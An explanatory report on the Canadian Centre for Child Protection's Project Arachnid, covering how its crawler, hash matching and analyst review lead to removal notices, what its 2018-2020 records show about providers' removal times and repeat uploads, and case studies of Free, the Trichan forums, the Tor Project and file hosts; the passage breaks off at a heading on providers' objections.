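# Project Arachnid: how the Canadian Centre for Child Protection finds abuse images online, and what AI-generated material changes

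## How Project Arachnid finds, matches and reports images

Project Arachnid combines a web crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and follows their links, with a set of tools for getting images of child sexual abuse taken off the internet. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity in Winnipeg, launched it in January 2017. C3P also runs Cybertip.ca, Canada's national tipline, where the public can report the sexual exploitation of children online. Because a tipline can act only on what people report, C3P uses Arachnid to search for further copies, starting from those reports, and asks the companies that help put them online to take them down.

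Project Arachnid mainly targets child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which here means images or video likely to meet a criminal definition in many countries. According to its own overview, by 1 July 2026 the system had processed more than 176 billion images, flagged more than 126 million files for human review and sent more than 141 million removal notices. There are fewer files than notices because the system sends a new notice every day that a file stays up.

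### From a web address to a removal notice

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Project Arachnid* (2021), a report on the system's records from 2018 to 2020, describes the process in detail. It can start when someone reports the address of a worrying web page to Cybertip.ca. If the page is public, the crawler visits it and fetches the media on it, which may be images, videos or archive files (many files bundled into one).

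The address could also have come from a company, since participating firms can send addresses or files straight to Arachnid. Or the crawler could have found the page itself while checking places on the ordinary web and the dark web that have hosted CSAM before. Where it goes next depends heavily on links and public tips rather than a fixed list of sites, so a rise or fall in detections is weak evidence about how much material exists.

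Survivors can submit images to the system. C3P's *Terms of Use* for its upload page, last updated in December 2024, allow submissions from the person in the image, if they were under 18 at the time, and from a parent or guardian, the police or a support organisation. Survivors and parents must already have been in contact with C3P, the police or another support group. An analyst then classifies the file, and if it qualifies, Arachnid sends removal requests wherever it finds a copy. Many survivors who ask for this help tell C3P they are exhausted from searching the web for their own images.

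For each file it fetches, the system computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, and compares it with the hashes of verified media. Verified media are files an analyst has already assessed as CSAM or as "harmful-abusive", C3P's category for images that harm a child but may not be criminal. If the hash matches and the file is on the ordinary web, the system automatically sends a removal notice.

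If a file matches nothing in the database, C3P treats it as suspect media only when it comes from a website that also hosts known CSAM. An analyst reviews suspect media and decides whether each file is CSAM, harmful-abusive or neither. If the file is CSAM or harmful-abusive, its hash is added to the database, and the system sends a notice if the file is still online. Often the file is no longer online by then, because it has waited in a queue that held more than 32 million files in 2021. Adding the hash still allows the system to recognise every later copy without another review.

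Several companies may help put the same image online, so C3P has to choose which to notify. One may run the website, another may own the servers, and a content delivery network may sit in between to speed up loading. This report calls all of them providers. C3P notifies the provider that it believes has the most immediate control over the file. C3P's *Project Arachnid Privacy Policy*, updated in June 2024, allows for notices to the website's operator, its host or both, and sometimes C3P works through a hotline in the provider's own country. A company can also register its domain so that notices come to it instead of its hosting provider, according to *Shield by Project Arachnid* (2021), an entry in a database of tools run by the children's charity Childhood. Arachnid's figures for any single company probably understate its part, since they usually count only the provider that C3P chose to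 notify.

After the first notice, the crawler returns to the address every 24 hours until it no longer finds the file. Each time the file is still there, Project Arachnid sends another notice. Under its terms for survivors, C3P can only request removal, and each company decides whether to comply. Some operators never respond, including those of the Trichan forums, a network of imageboards.

### Exact and perceptual hashes

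The automatic part of this process depends on what counts as a match. An exact hash, such as SHA-1, matches only identical files, because any change to a file produces an unrelated value. The SHA-1 value of the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins 2fd4e1c6, but if "dog" is changed to "cog", it begins de9f2c7f. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper from the British communications regulator Ofcom, explains that altering one pixel of a photograph has the same effect on this type of hash. Exact hashes are useful because two files with the same value are almost certainly the same file. But websites routinely resize and recompress pictures, and every such copy gets a new exact hash.

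A perceptual hash gives similar values to pictures that look similar. Arachnid uses PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed in 2009 to detect CSAM. The example below uses average hashing instead of PhotoDNA. Average hashing is a much simpler public technique that Ofcom also describes.

Shrink the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares. Work out the average brightness of all 64. Then write 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each of the others, which gives a string of 64 bits. To compare two pictures, count the positions at which their strings differ, a number known as the Hamming distance. Suppose the average is 120, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and someone saves the picture again at a lower quality that leaves the average where it was. One row of the grid might change like this:

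| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original brightness | 200 | 190 | 125 | 60 | 40 | 118 | 180 | 210 |
| Original bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Brightness in the copy | 198 | 191 | 119 | 62 | 41 | 121 | 179 | 208 |
| Bit in the copy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every brightness value has changed a little, but only the third and sixth bits flip, because those squares were already close to the average. If the other seven rows add one more flipped bit, the two hashes differ in 3 of 64 places. If the threshold counts any difference of 8 or fewer places as a match, the copy still matches the original. Changing a single pixel of the full-size photograph would probably flip no bits, since each square averages thousands of pixels, but it would completely change the SHA-1 value.

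The best threshold depends on which mistakes are worse. A looser threshold catches copies that have changed more, but it also starts to match unrelated pictures. A rough estimate for the toy hash treats each bit comparison between two unrelated pictures as a coin toss. The chance of their hashes differing in 8 places or fewer is then about 1 in 3.6 billion. At a threshold of 16, it is about 1 in 26,000.

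The system compares each picture with the whole database. Against a million stored hashes, an innocent picture would on average produce about 39 false matches at a threshold of 16. At a threshold of 8, roughly one innocent picture in 3,600 would produce a false match, which is still a lot for a crawler that processes billions of pictures. Real photographs would produce more false matches than coin tosses would, because so many share a layout, such as a bright sky over darker ground. Practical systems use better hashes than this one, but Ofcom knows of none that avoids both false matches and missed ones. Its paper shows two unrelated, unedited photographs that have the same value under NeuralHash, a perceptual hash from Apple.

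C3P's terms for the upload page describe both exact and close matching, but state that it sends removal requests when Arachnid detects the exact image or video at a location where C3P can email the host or the site's owner. This suggests that a close match brings a file to an analyst and does not trigger a notice by itself. That would be cautious, since a false match would take up some of an analyst's time without putting somebody's lawful photograph at risk. This is an inference, though, and C3P's 2021 report refers simply to a match between fingerprints, without saying whether it must be exact.

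Both kinds of hash compare whole pictures and do not recognise the people or things in them. Ofcom gives the example that two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers might. So a new photograph of a child will normally go unmatched even if earlier images of that child are in the database, and so will a newly AI-generated image.

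### Who classifies the images

Outsiders can do little to check a hash database like this because in most cases they could not lawfully view the files behind it. Its accuracy therefore depends largely on the people who decide what goes in. The hashes of verified media come mainly from C3P's own analysts, analysts at other tiplines, and Canadian and international police. C3P stores the suspected files as well as their hashes. Ofcom notes that keeping the originals makes it possible to check whether a match is right, though doing so can be costly and in some cases illegal. A provider that receives a notice can look at the file on its own service, but it must rely on C3P for the history behind the classification.

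As of July 2026, 76 analysts at 18 organisations in 17 countries classify material for Arachnid. They work together through the Arachnid Orb, a device C3P created in 2017 for hotlines and child protection groups abroad. C3P's *Disrupting the worldwide spread of child sexual abuse material*, a press release for the project's eighth anniversary in 2025, includes statements from several partners: Australia's eSafety Commissioner (which joined in 2019), Child Focus in Belgium, ECPAT Sweden, Save the Children Finland and CRCA Albania. C3P requires everyone who classifies material to have training and security screening, and to do the work only in offices closed to other people. Partner hotlines may also use Arachnid's hashes in their own operations on request, so that their staff do not have to assess files that others have already assessed.

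The analysts apply a wider standard than the criminal law. C3P adopted it in 2019, in a framework titled *How we are Failing Children*, and the harmful-abusive category comes from it. The category includes, for example, the opening frames of a known abuse recording, which may show nothing criminal on their own. It also covers swimwear photographs copied from social media to a site that sexualises children, and images of physical violence against a child.

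C3P argues that criminal definitions tend to judge an image by what it shows, whereas the harm to the child also depends on how the image was made and where it now circulates. If providers removed only clearly criminal images, other images from the same series would stay up, and the child would be no less identifiable in them. C3P adds that many providers already forbid such material in their terms of service, for example under rules on privacy or on unauthorised images of minors.

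This is a reasonable position for a child protection charity, but it means that some notices may be appeals to a company's own rules. A CSAM notice alerts the company to something that is probably a crime to host, whereas a provider that refuses to remove harmful-abusive material is not necessarily breaking any law. Harmful-abusive material made up about 35% of the verified files that Arachnid detected between 2018 and 2020.

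### Shield

The crawler finds an image only after someone has published it. Shield by Project Arachnid is an interface that lets website operators and hosting companies check files themselves against Arachnid's hashes of known CSAM and harmful-abusive images. They can check existing files as well as new uploads, ideally before the uploads go live.

The typical user of Shield may be a small site with no moderation team. In *Combating child abuse content*, a post on a forum for users of the image-hosting software Chevereto, a site operator describes removing content after a report that originated with Cybertip.ca, then seeing it reappear a few days later. The operator quotes the tipline's suggestion to try Shield, where a site submits images or web addresses and learns whether each contains known CSAM. Cloudflare's *Arachnid Shield API*, a short entry in the network company's directory, confirms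 that when a site sends an address, Shield fetches the file and scans it. A provider can also send only the hashes of its files.

The service is free. To prevent abuse, C3P reviews each request for access, according to mkerala's *Guide*, a set of instructions on the same forum. Services with too much traffic to send every file out for checking can apply for the Arachnid hash list and scan on their own machines. Project Arachnid's *Best Practices for Reducing the Availability of CSAM on Internet Based Services* also recommends rescanning old files periodically, because the database keeps growing and a file that matched nothing last year may match now. Many companies that rent out servers cannot look inside their customers' files, so C3P advises them to require such checks in their contracts and enforce that requirement.

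Under its privacy policy, C3P keeps a hash of each image and video that Arachnid collects. It stores personal information in Manitoba and keeps it no longer than the project's purposes and the law require. Organisations that use C3P's data must also meet strict privacy obligations. The policy sets no separate retention period for files that providers submit through Shield, the great majority of which are presumably innocent. A company that handles its users' private photographs would want to know how long C3P keeps such files before sending them, or would send hashes instead.

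Evidence about who uses Shield is thin. Chevereto's *Everything you need to run your own media driven platform* lists it among the software's built-in integrations, which a site owner switches on by entering an access key. That makes Chevereto a named adopter, but it doesn't show how many sites have switched Shield on. The *TC Transparency Report 2021* from the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance, names Project Arachnid among the databases to which members contribute. It reports that 92% of members gave hashes or keywords to at least one such database, but this figure doesn't measure how many check uploads with Shield.

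There appear to be no public figures on how much material Shield has blocked. Project Arachnid's eight-year summary describes services using it "to great effect", and Cybertip.ca promised a "significant reduction" in illegal material in a message on the Chevereto forum, though neither gives a number. These claims are plausible, since a site that refuses known files at upload should host fewer of them, but nobody outside C3P can tell how large the effect is.

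### What the crawler cannot reach

Arachnid's crawler works on the open web, on pages that any visitor can load. It cannot reach most social media posts, because they sit behind a login. It also cannot reach private messages or end-to-end encrypted services, on which only the sender and recipient can read messages. C3P calls its own totals a "gross underestimation" for this reason, and cites the large volumes that big technology companies report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports. Arachnid's records therefore include many obscure image hosts and few well-known platforms, and a platform's absence from them is not evidence that it has no abuse images. Shield fills part of this gap by letting platforms check uploads that an outside crawler cannot fetch, though it cannot check messages that the platforms themselves cannot read.

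The crawler can visit onion services, which are websites reachable only through the Tor anonymity network. Their location is hidden, so C3P cannot identify a provider to notify and can only record what the crawler found. Onion services held about 3% of the verified files from 2018 to 2020. Crawling them is still worthwhile because people there often post links to files on the ordinary web, where C3P can notify the provider.

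The database covers teenagers less well than young children. Analysts can usually recognise a young child from the image alone, but confirming an older adolescent's age often requires outside information, which may not exist. Police and hotlines have also prioritised younger victims for years. Interpol's "baseline" category, which isolates material that nearly every country would treat as criminal, covers only children who have not reached puberty or show its very first signs. As a result, the hash collections are skewed towards young children, and so are the detections of the crawler, which depends on them. The baseline also requires a real child, so it excludes artificially created images.

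## What Arachnid's records show about removal times

The best evidence on how quickly providers respond to Arachnid is more than five years old. It comes from a June 2021 study by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), which uses Arachnid's records from 2018 to 2020 and gives removal times for named companies. C3P holds the data, and its staff did all the analysis.

Over the three years, Arachnid made 5,416,713 detections of verified media. C3P counts every sighting as a detection, so one image on five websites counts as five. Arachnid targeted 626,110 files for removal and sent 3,834,877 notices about them to 761 providers.

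Much of the fall from 5.4 million to 626,110 comes from how C3P counts files. An archive file may hold hundreds of images, but C3P often records its removal as that of a single file. The smaller figure also excludes files that vanished before review and files on onion services. Archives on the file host of Free, a French telecommunications company, account for nearly half of all detections, more than any other host. Arachnid tracks Free differently from other companies, so C3P leaves it out of the tables that compare providers.

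### How long files stayed up

C3P measures removal time from the notice to the last day the crawler found the file at the same address. It rounds anything under 24 hours up to one day.

| Removal time in days | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median (half of files gone) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90th percentile (nine in ten gone) | 161 | 26 | 38 | 42 |

So at least half of the files disappeared within a day of the notice, while about a tenth stayed up for 42 days or more. C3P's study calls 42 days "seven weeks", but it is six. The accompanying C3P press release, *New data-driven report shows depth of internet companies' failure to curb spread* (2021), gives only "42+ days".

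C3P attributes the slow removals of 2018 to its own inexperience and to sending some notices through regional organisations. In 2019 it began to notify companies directly. That probably helped, but the mix of companies changed at the same time. At six image hosts in the study, nine in ten files were gone within six days. Those hosts accounted for 11% of targeted files in 2018 and 35% in 2019, so overall removal times would probably have improved even if no company had become faster.

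C3P says removals were slower in 2020 partly because more of that year's notices concerned older adolescents. The 90th percentile removal time was 56 days for CSAM of older adolescents and 40 days for CSAM of younger children. C3P suggests that companies may see images of teenagers as less serious, may dispute that they are CSAM, or may judge them by appearance without knowing their history. In one case, a company argued that a girl in several images was an adult, based on other information online. She may have been an adult by then, but she was 15 when the pictures were taken. The company eventually removed them all, though one took nine days.

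This explanation is reasonable, but most of the evidence for it comes from one company. Serverel, an American firm that rents out servers, hosted 66,824 of the 83,030 targeted files of older adolescents, or 80%. If companies in general were slower to remove images of older adolescents, Serverel should have left them up longer than images of younger children. Notices repeat daily, so the number per file roughly indicates how long a file stayed up. Serverel received 9.5 notices per file for older adolescents and 9.9 for younger children, which suggests that it left both up for about the same time.

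Across all the other providers together, the averages were close, at 6.2 and 5.7. Cloudflare's were much further apart, at 7.6 and 3.7. C3P's account may well be right for some companies, but much of the difference in the headline figures seems to come from Serverel being slow with everything. Serverel's share of targeted files also rose from 3% in 2019 to 23% in 2020, which would help explain why removal times worsened that year.

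Removal times for harmful-abusive material were slightly shorter, with a 90th percentile of 37 days. This is weak evidence that companies accept C3P's wider standard. This material made up over a third of verified detections but less than 2% of targeted files, so the study's removal times are almost entirely for CSAM.

### Files that come back

C3P also calculates a recidivism rate to see whether companies stop the same files from returning. The rate is the share of files targeted for removal that C3P had already flagged to the same provider. A file counts as a repeat if its SHA-1 value matches that of an earlier file on the same service at a different address. The rate was 20.7% in 2018, 49.2% in 2019 and 54.9% in 2020. Of the 761 providers, 41% had at least one repeat.

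The table below shows both measures for six providers. Notices per file is C3P's count of notices divided by its count of targeted files.

| Provider | Files targeted | Notices per file | Median removal time (days) | 90th percentile (days) | Recidivism rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagevenue | 143,892 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 87.5% |
| Serverel | 72,412 | 9.4 | 6 | 60 | 93.5% |
| Cloudflare | 49,183 | 3.7 | 1 | 27 | 48.6% |
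| Trichan forums | 34,157 | 21.7 | 1 | 138 | 26.2% |
| NFOrce Entertainment | 23,211 | 9.4 | 8 | 70 | 5.9% |
| ImageBam | 6,339 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 | 3.2% |

The image hosts Imagevenue and ImageBam both removed at least nine in ten files within a day, but Arachnid had previously flagged seven in eight of the files it found at Imagevenue on that same host, compared with about one in thirty at ImageBam. C3P suggests that some fast companies process its notices automatically, which a company could do without checking new uploads against the files it has already deleted.

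C3P warns against ranking companies by this rate. One site's users may keep uploading the same old files while another's upload new ones, and the second site will have a lower rate even if it checks nothing. Imagevenue also had far more flagged files that could return. Still, its 87.5% rate is hard to excuse, because every repeat in this measure is an exact copy. Imagevenue could have caught these copies with a list of the SHA-1 values of files it had already removed, without PhotoDNA or anyone else's database.

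Serverel's 93.5% is weaker evidence of neglect, because a company that only rents out servers may be unable to see its customers' files.

The overall rate must have risen between 2018 and 2020 partly because Arachnid had few earlier notices to match against when it started, and the published figures don't show how much of the increase this explains. Suppose that users of a site upload the same 100 files every year and the site never checks uploads. Arachnid would record no repeats in the first year and 100% in the second, though the site behaved the same way in both. C3P similarly notes that an established site will have a higher rate than a new site with identical files.

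Exact matching, by contrast, misses altered copies, so the true share of returning images is probably higher. The calculation covers 449,070 files, about 177,000 fewer than Arachnid targeted, and C3P does not explain the difference.

### Why notices are not images

C3P most often publicises the number of notices, which is easy to mistake for the number of images. The Trichan forums, whose operators mostly ignored C3P, received 742,407 notices for 34,157 files, or about 22 per file. Imagevenue received 169,384 notices for 143,892 files, or about 1.2 per file. Imagevenue had about four times as many targeted files as the Trichan forums but received about a quarter as many notices.

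The same effect distorts comparisons between countries. Of all notices, 49% concerned files on servers in the Netherlands, 33% in the United States and 5% in Canada. These shares are an unreliable guide to where the material is, because one uncooperative customer of one hosting company can move a country up the list. The Trichan forums alone accounted for 38% of the Dutch notices, Serverel for about half of the American ones, and Imagevenue for 94% of the Canadian ones.

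The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) sometimes blurs the distinction between removal notices and the images and videos they target. Its 2025 press release for Arachnid's eighth anniversary gives nearly 50 million as both the number of notices and the number of images and videos it had acted against. C3P was more careful in 2022, when it reported that 11.2 million notices had led to the removal of six million images.

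### What the removal times leave out

Arachnid's removal times are counted from when it sends a notice, and only the provider can know how long the file was online before that. The uncounted period includes any time the file spent in C3P's own review queue. If the crawler finds an unknown file in January, an analyst confirms it in June and the host deletes it the next day, the recorded removal time is one day, even though the child's image was online for at least five months. The figures measure how companies respond to notices and are a much weaker guide to how long images stay online.

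C3P acknowledges that a file can also disappear for reasons unrelated to the notice. For example, the Trichan forums had a median removal time of one day, the same as ImageBam's, even though their operators were largely unresponsive. C3P explains that removal times there fell sharply once hosting companies withdrew their services and the content went offline.

The 2020 data also understate removal times for files that were still online at the end of the year. C3P counts only the time up to 31 December, so a file first reported on 1 December and still online at New Year is recorded as lasting about a month, however long it eventually stayed up. The effect is greatest for files reported late in the year. The true 90th percentile for 2020 was probably higher than 38 days, and the deterioration since 2019 was probably worse than C3P reported.

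The totals for each company also depend on which pages the crawler has reached. Imagevenue's total surged in late 2019 after Arachnid discovered a group of websites that stored their images on Imagevenue. The company may have hosted just as much abuse material the year before, on pages the crawler had not yet reached.

C3P also uses the data to campaign. The 2021 study ends with eight recommendations to governments, including a legal duty of care with financial penalties and compulsory scanning for known images. According to its *Press & Media* page, C3P welcomed a Canadian online safety bill in June 2026, and in November it announced new federal funding, which it expects will let it "vastly expand its operations". This campaigning and funding don't make the counts wrong, and C3P is open about most of the limits above. But no outsider has the records to check the counts, and C3P's interpretations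 need more caution than its counts. For example, it treats high recidivism as a sign that companies don't use basic matching tools. That explanation fits Imagevenue well but is much less certain for a firm that only rents out servers.

### The totals since 2020

For later years, C3P has published mainly running totals. The 2019 figures below come from a July C3P press release and a November count reported by Apolitical, a site for public servants. The 2021 row combines the study's count of suspect media with parliamentary testimony by C3P's director, published on openparliament.ca. The 2022 row comes from C3P's *Global tool disrupting international distribution of child sexual abuse imagery*, and the 2025 and 2026 rows come from Project Arachnid's eight-year summary and current overview.

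| Date | Notices sent since launch | Files flagged for review | Images processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | nearly 4 million | over 9 million | not given |
| November 2019 | not given | over 13 million | 91 billion |
| 2021 | over 6.7 million | 37.9 million | over 126 billion |
| 2022 | over 10.8 million | over 42.7 million | not given |
| 2025 | over 47 million | not given | not given |
| 1 July 2026 | over 141 million | over 126 million | over 176 billion |

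These totals are hard to reconcile. According to the 2021 study, Arachnid sent 2.2 million notices in 2018 and 2019 combined. To reach a total of nearly 4 million by July 2019, it must have sent at least about 1.7 million in 2017, its first year, which is more than three times as many as in 2018. In 2024 testimony on openparliament.ca, C3P told parliamentarians that Arachnid had sent over 40 million notices and was sending roughly 10,000 a day. But getting from 11.2 million in 2022 to 40 million in 2024 would take about 26,000 a day, even spread over three full years. C3P may have changed what it counts as a notice, or may sometimes count only new requests.

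The increase after 2025 is far larger. About two-thirds of all the notices Arachnid has sent date from the last year and a half of the record. That is an average of at least 170,000 a day, compared with about 3,500 a day between 2018 and 2020.

C3P appears to have published no explanation for the increase in notices. More crawling can't account for it, because images processed rose by only about 40% between 2021 and 2026, while notices grew about twentyfold. Files that nobody removes could account for the entire increase. At one notice a day, about 172,000 files that stayed up for the whole eighteen months would generate 94 million notices. C3P could also be notifying more companies about each file, or adding hashes that match many more copies. The public totals aren't detailed enough to tell these explanations apart.

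Arachnid's records also don't show that AI caused the rise in notices. *Canadian Centre for Child Protection warns of "growing wave" of online abuse*, an article in Future of Good, a Canadian news outlet for charities, quotes C3P's research director, Jacques Marcoux, on a sharp rise in abuse images since AI tools became public. Marcoux was describing what the crawler finds and did not give this as the reason for the rise in notices. He also said that Arachnid cannot tell AI-generated images from real ones without human review. C3P would need to publish its analysts' classifications before anyone could say how much of the increase is AI-generated CSAM.

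People elsewhere in this field have misread rising totals. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), an audit of disclosures by 16 American internet platforms and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), criticises "alarmist" talk of an explosion in online child exploitation. It compares the growth in reports with the growth in social media accounts, since more users can mean more reports even if the rate of abuse stays the same. Arachnid's totals include no similar comparison.

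The review queue has also grown, though C3P no longer states its length alongside the totals. In the 2021 study, analysts had assessed 5.0 million of 37.9 million suspect files, or 13%. At the pace of the previous three years, they would have needed about twenty more years to review the rest, even if the crawler had found nothing new. By 2022 the queue had reached 35 million.

Capacity has increased since then. Protect Children, a Finnish partner organisation, reports that it alone has now analysed over four million images, nearly as many as the whole network assessed in the study period. But the 126 million files flagged by July 2026 come to about 1.7 million for each of the 76 current analysts. Unless review has become much faster, many new files are still waiting for it, and their removal time is not yet being counted.

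There appear to be no removal times for individual providers from Arachnid after 2020. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's research page still presents the findings of the 2021 study. Other organisations have published newer measurements. Lone, Gañán and van Eeten (2023), in *CSAM Hosting Monitor Report March 2023*, tracked takedown speed in a separate dataset and corroborated the data with the providers, which C3P's study did not do. NCMEC (2024) lists average response times for individual companies in 2023, such as 4.5 days for CNservers across 101 notifications. Its list covers only companies that responded, so it cannot show how long files stay online at those that ignore notices.

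## Case studies of hosts that did not remove material

At least half of the files that Arachnid reported between 2018 and 2020 came down within a day, but some companies left files up for months. C3P sorts companies into five types by how they respond. Proactive companies, mostly large technology firms, look for abuse material and try to keep it off their services. Reactive companies remove it when notified but do little to prevent it. Resistant companies dispute notices because they doubt that an image shows a child or is illegal. Non-compliant companies ignore notices or refuse to remove material that is clearly CSAM. Complicit companies knowingly allow it and may protect the customers responsible.

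Arachnid's records don't always show which type a company is. The file stays up whether a company never opens its abuse mailbox or reads every notice and shields its customer, but only the second company is complicit. A company can also change type, as the French telecommunications company Free did within days in June 2021.

### Free

Free ran a file host where anyone could upload large files without an account. Between 2018 and 2020, Arachnid found more than 18,000 archives there, holding nearly 1.1 million images and videos. Many pages linked to the same archives, so this one service accounted for 48% of all detections.

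C3P began sending Free lists of links in 2018. On 18 May 2021, nearly 3,000 of the archives it had reported were still online. The upload page's design had not changed since 2008, and its link for reporting illegal content led to an error. C3P took this as a sign that Free had paid the service little attention for years. Neglect seems a better description than outright refusal. If C3P had reported all 18,000 archives, about five in six were gone by then, either because Free deleted them or because they had expired.

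C3P published these findings on 8 June 2021, and *Forbes* covered them the next day. *Uncovering and Overcoming Offender Tactics for Distributing Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Barker, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) reports that within days Free deleted every file C3P had reported and limited uploads to its own internet customers, which three years of notices had not achieved. This speed suggests that Free had always been able to fix the problem but had not made it a priority.

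Pressure from the French government had achieved less. In 2007 the culture minister asked Free to restrict or delete the same service because people were using it to share pirated material, and the government threatened the company's application for a 3G mobile licence. The service was still accepting anonymous uploads nearly fourteen years later.

Barker and her co-authors work for C3P, so this is one side's account. *Forbes* reported in July 2021 on a public dispute over how Free had handled the alerts. Free's restrictions closed off Arachnid's largest source, but some of the same archives may have moved to other hosts, and no one appears to have measured where the uploaders went next.

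### The Trichan forums

The Trichan forums were a group of imageboards devoted mainly to the sexual exploitation of children, so bad publicity was never likely to make their operators remove material. The forums had run for at least seven years, largely from servers in the Netherlands. In March 2019 Arachnid began detecting so much material there that C3P had to rework the crawler. The operators left most of the reported files up, and eventually C3P's emails to them bounced.

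C3P then turned to the companies that kept the forums online. A website's hosting company buys its connection from larger networks, and any of these companies can cut the site off. To persuade them, C3P's analysts assessed a sample of 51,917 images from the forums. They judged about 34% likely to be CSAM and the rest to be possible CSAM or harmful-abusive material. Some companies still resisted and told C3P to send its notices to the Dutch hotline instead. After repeated exchanges, several blocked the forums' addresses.

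As the forums moved from host to host, C3P contacted each new one. The forums went offline for about three months, then returned with slightly altered copies of their images. Arachnid's perceptual hash, PhotoDNA, still matched them, and C3P kept sending notices. When the latest host also withdrew its service, the operators gave up. They wrote in their closing message that the forums had been shut down more than two dozen times and that they could no longer afford to continue.

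If the operators were telling the truth, the cost of constant moves succeeded where hundreds of thousands of removal notices had failed. No law required any company in the chain to drop the customer, so this worked only because enough of them agreed to help. Salter and Richardson (2021), whose study of the campaign C3P cites, found that some of the companies had not known about the material and others seemed not to care.

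Another drawback is that a network carrying a site's traffic can block the whole site but cannot delete a single picture from it. Blocking was easy to justify for forums dedicated to abuse, but it would be much harder to justify for a general image host with millions of lawful files, even if that host ignored every notice.

### The Tor Project

C3P has no hosting company to notify about an onion service, so in 2024 it began notifying the Tor Project, the American non-profit that develops the network's software. The software lets people visit ordinary websites without revealing their internet address. It also lets people run onion services, which are the main subject of C3P's complaint.

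The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *CSAM distribution on Tor is not inevitable*, a statement by its director of technology from August 2025, sets out the figures. Since 2017 Arachnid had identified 44,336 onion services that directly hosted CSAM, and 2,853,485 images and videos on them. The statement also lists the counts that C3P sent to the Tor Project for ten periods of 2024. Three of those periods lasted eight days each:

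| Period in 2024 | Onion services hosting CSAM | Images and videos found on them |
|---|---|---|
| 10–17 March | 5,240 | 424,949 |
| 3–10 April | 20,918 | 464,263 |
| 11–18 April | 14,126 | 419,985 |

Between March and early April the number of onion services quadrupled while the number of images rose by only 9%, most likely because many of the addresses led to copies of the same sites. The figure of 44,336 is therefore best read as a count of addresses, and the number of separately run websites is probably far smaller. The number of images is a better guide to scale.

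C3P argues that the Tor Project has intervened before when the integrity of its network was under threat, and could make a similar effort for children. It calls this a matter of values rather than technical feasibility, but its statement doesn't describe a particular change to the software. Barker and colleagues want the Tor Project to stop developing onion services or, failing that, to build in safeguards against child abuse. They argue that people could still browse the internet anonymously after either change.

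According to the same paper, the Tor Project describes its core mandate as defending the human rights to privacy and freedom through free, anonymous and uncensored access to the internet. When C3P made its case in *The Guardian* in August 2025, Alec Muffett, a privacy advocate who writes about onion services, called the article "an extended propaganda rant" in a headline and pointed out that the newspaper has its own onion address. News organisations also run onion services, and would lose them if the Tor Project dropped the technology.

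How much weight that deserves depends partly on how people use onion services, which is hard to measure on a network built for anonymity. Barker and colleagues cite a 2016 study that estimated that over 80% of visits to onion services concerned sexual abuse, usually of children, and a 2024 study that found that a fifth of onion services shared CSAM. Visits are a poor measure of users, since crawlers and the police also visit these sites. Even so, these estimates suggest that abuse is not a marginal use of onion services.

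The two sides also have different people in mind. Barker and colleagues quote the political scientist Eric Jardine, who argued in 2018 that Tor's harms probably fall more heavily on liberal countries, while its benefits go more to people under repressive governments. C3P speaks for children whose images are circulating now. The Tor Project's mandate covers dissidents and whistleblowers, and it cannot easily offer them a network that hides everyone except criminals. The Tor Project also can't respond to a removal notice as an ordinary host could, because it doesn't hold the files. C3P itself says that the network's design makes the sites nearly impossible to locate, so C3P is in effect asking the Tor Project to redesign the network.

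Arachnid has found over 29.9 million images and videos of confirmed or suspected CSAM on the ordinary web that were linked from onion services. That is about ten times as many as it found on onion services, though the larger figure includes files that no analyst has confirmed. The companies hosting the linked files could delete them immediately, which would address part of the problem.

### What the file hosts have in common

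File hosts accounted for 93% of the abuse material that the Internet Watch Foundation, the British hotline, found in 2024. Barker and colleagues examined 93 file hosts between 2022 and 2024 to learn why some attract this material. All were on the ordinary web, offered free uploads and, according to Arachnid's records, had hosted abuse material. They were lesser-known services that seemed to do little or no moderation.

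The researchers recorded seven features of each host, mostly by reading its own pages. They also tried to upload the same harmless picture to each host three times through the Tor Browser. Sixty-three hosts (68%) accepted all three uploads, and 19 (20%) accepted none. At least 65 (70%) carried advertisements, and 77 (83%) sold premium accounts. More than half required an account, but none of these required proof of identity.

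The advertising figure means these hosts could be earning money from people who come for abuse material. The study doesn't show that any of them did, or that the owners knew.

A bigger weakness is that the researchers had no comparison group. They looked only at hosts where Arachnid had already found abuse material, so the figures can't show that accepting uploads from Tor attracts it. If 68% of all free file hosts accept such uploads, the result is not evidence that accepting them raises the risk. The paper's other half, an analysis of what offenders tell one another, does support the link but can't show how strong the effect is. The upload tests covered only a few of the points where Tor traffic joins the ordinary web, and some hosts may have changed their rules since. The researchers also withhold the hosts' names to avoid steering anyone towards them, so outsiders cannot repeat the checks.

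The paper's recommendations are fairly cheap to follow. It asks hosts to check uploads against hashes of known abuse material, block uploads from anonymity networks such as Tor, and verify their users or give unverified ones less storage for less time. It asks advertisers to check whether a site has a history of hosting abuse material before paying to appear on it. Blocking Tor would also shut out people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a source sending documents to a journalist. For services with many such users, the paper cites advice from the Australian Signals Directorate, a government cybersecurity agency, to monitor Tor traffic closely instead of blocking it.

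Barker and colleagues want researchers and file hosts to test whether these measures reduce the amount of abuse material. In 2021, Free limited uploads to identifiable customers, which is close to what they propose and would have been a useful case to study.

### What providers object to

Companies that resist notices have three main arguments, and they aren't all equally good.

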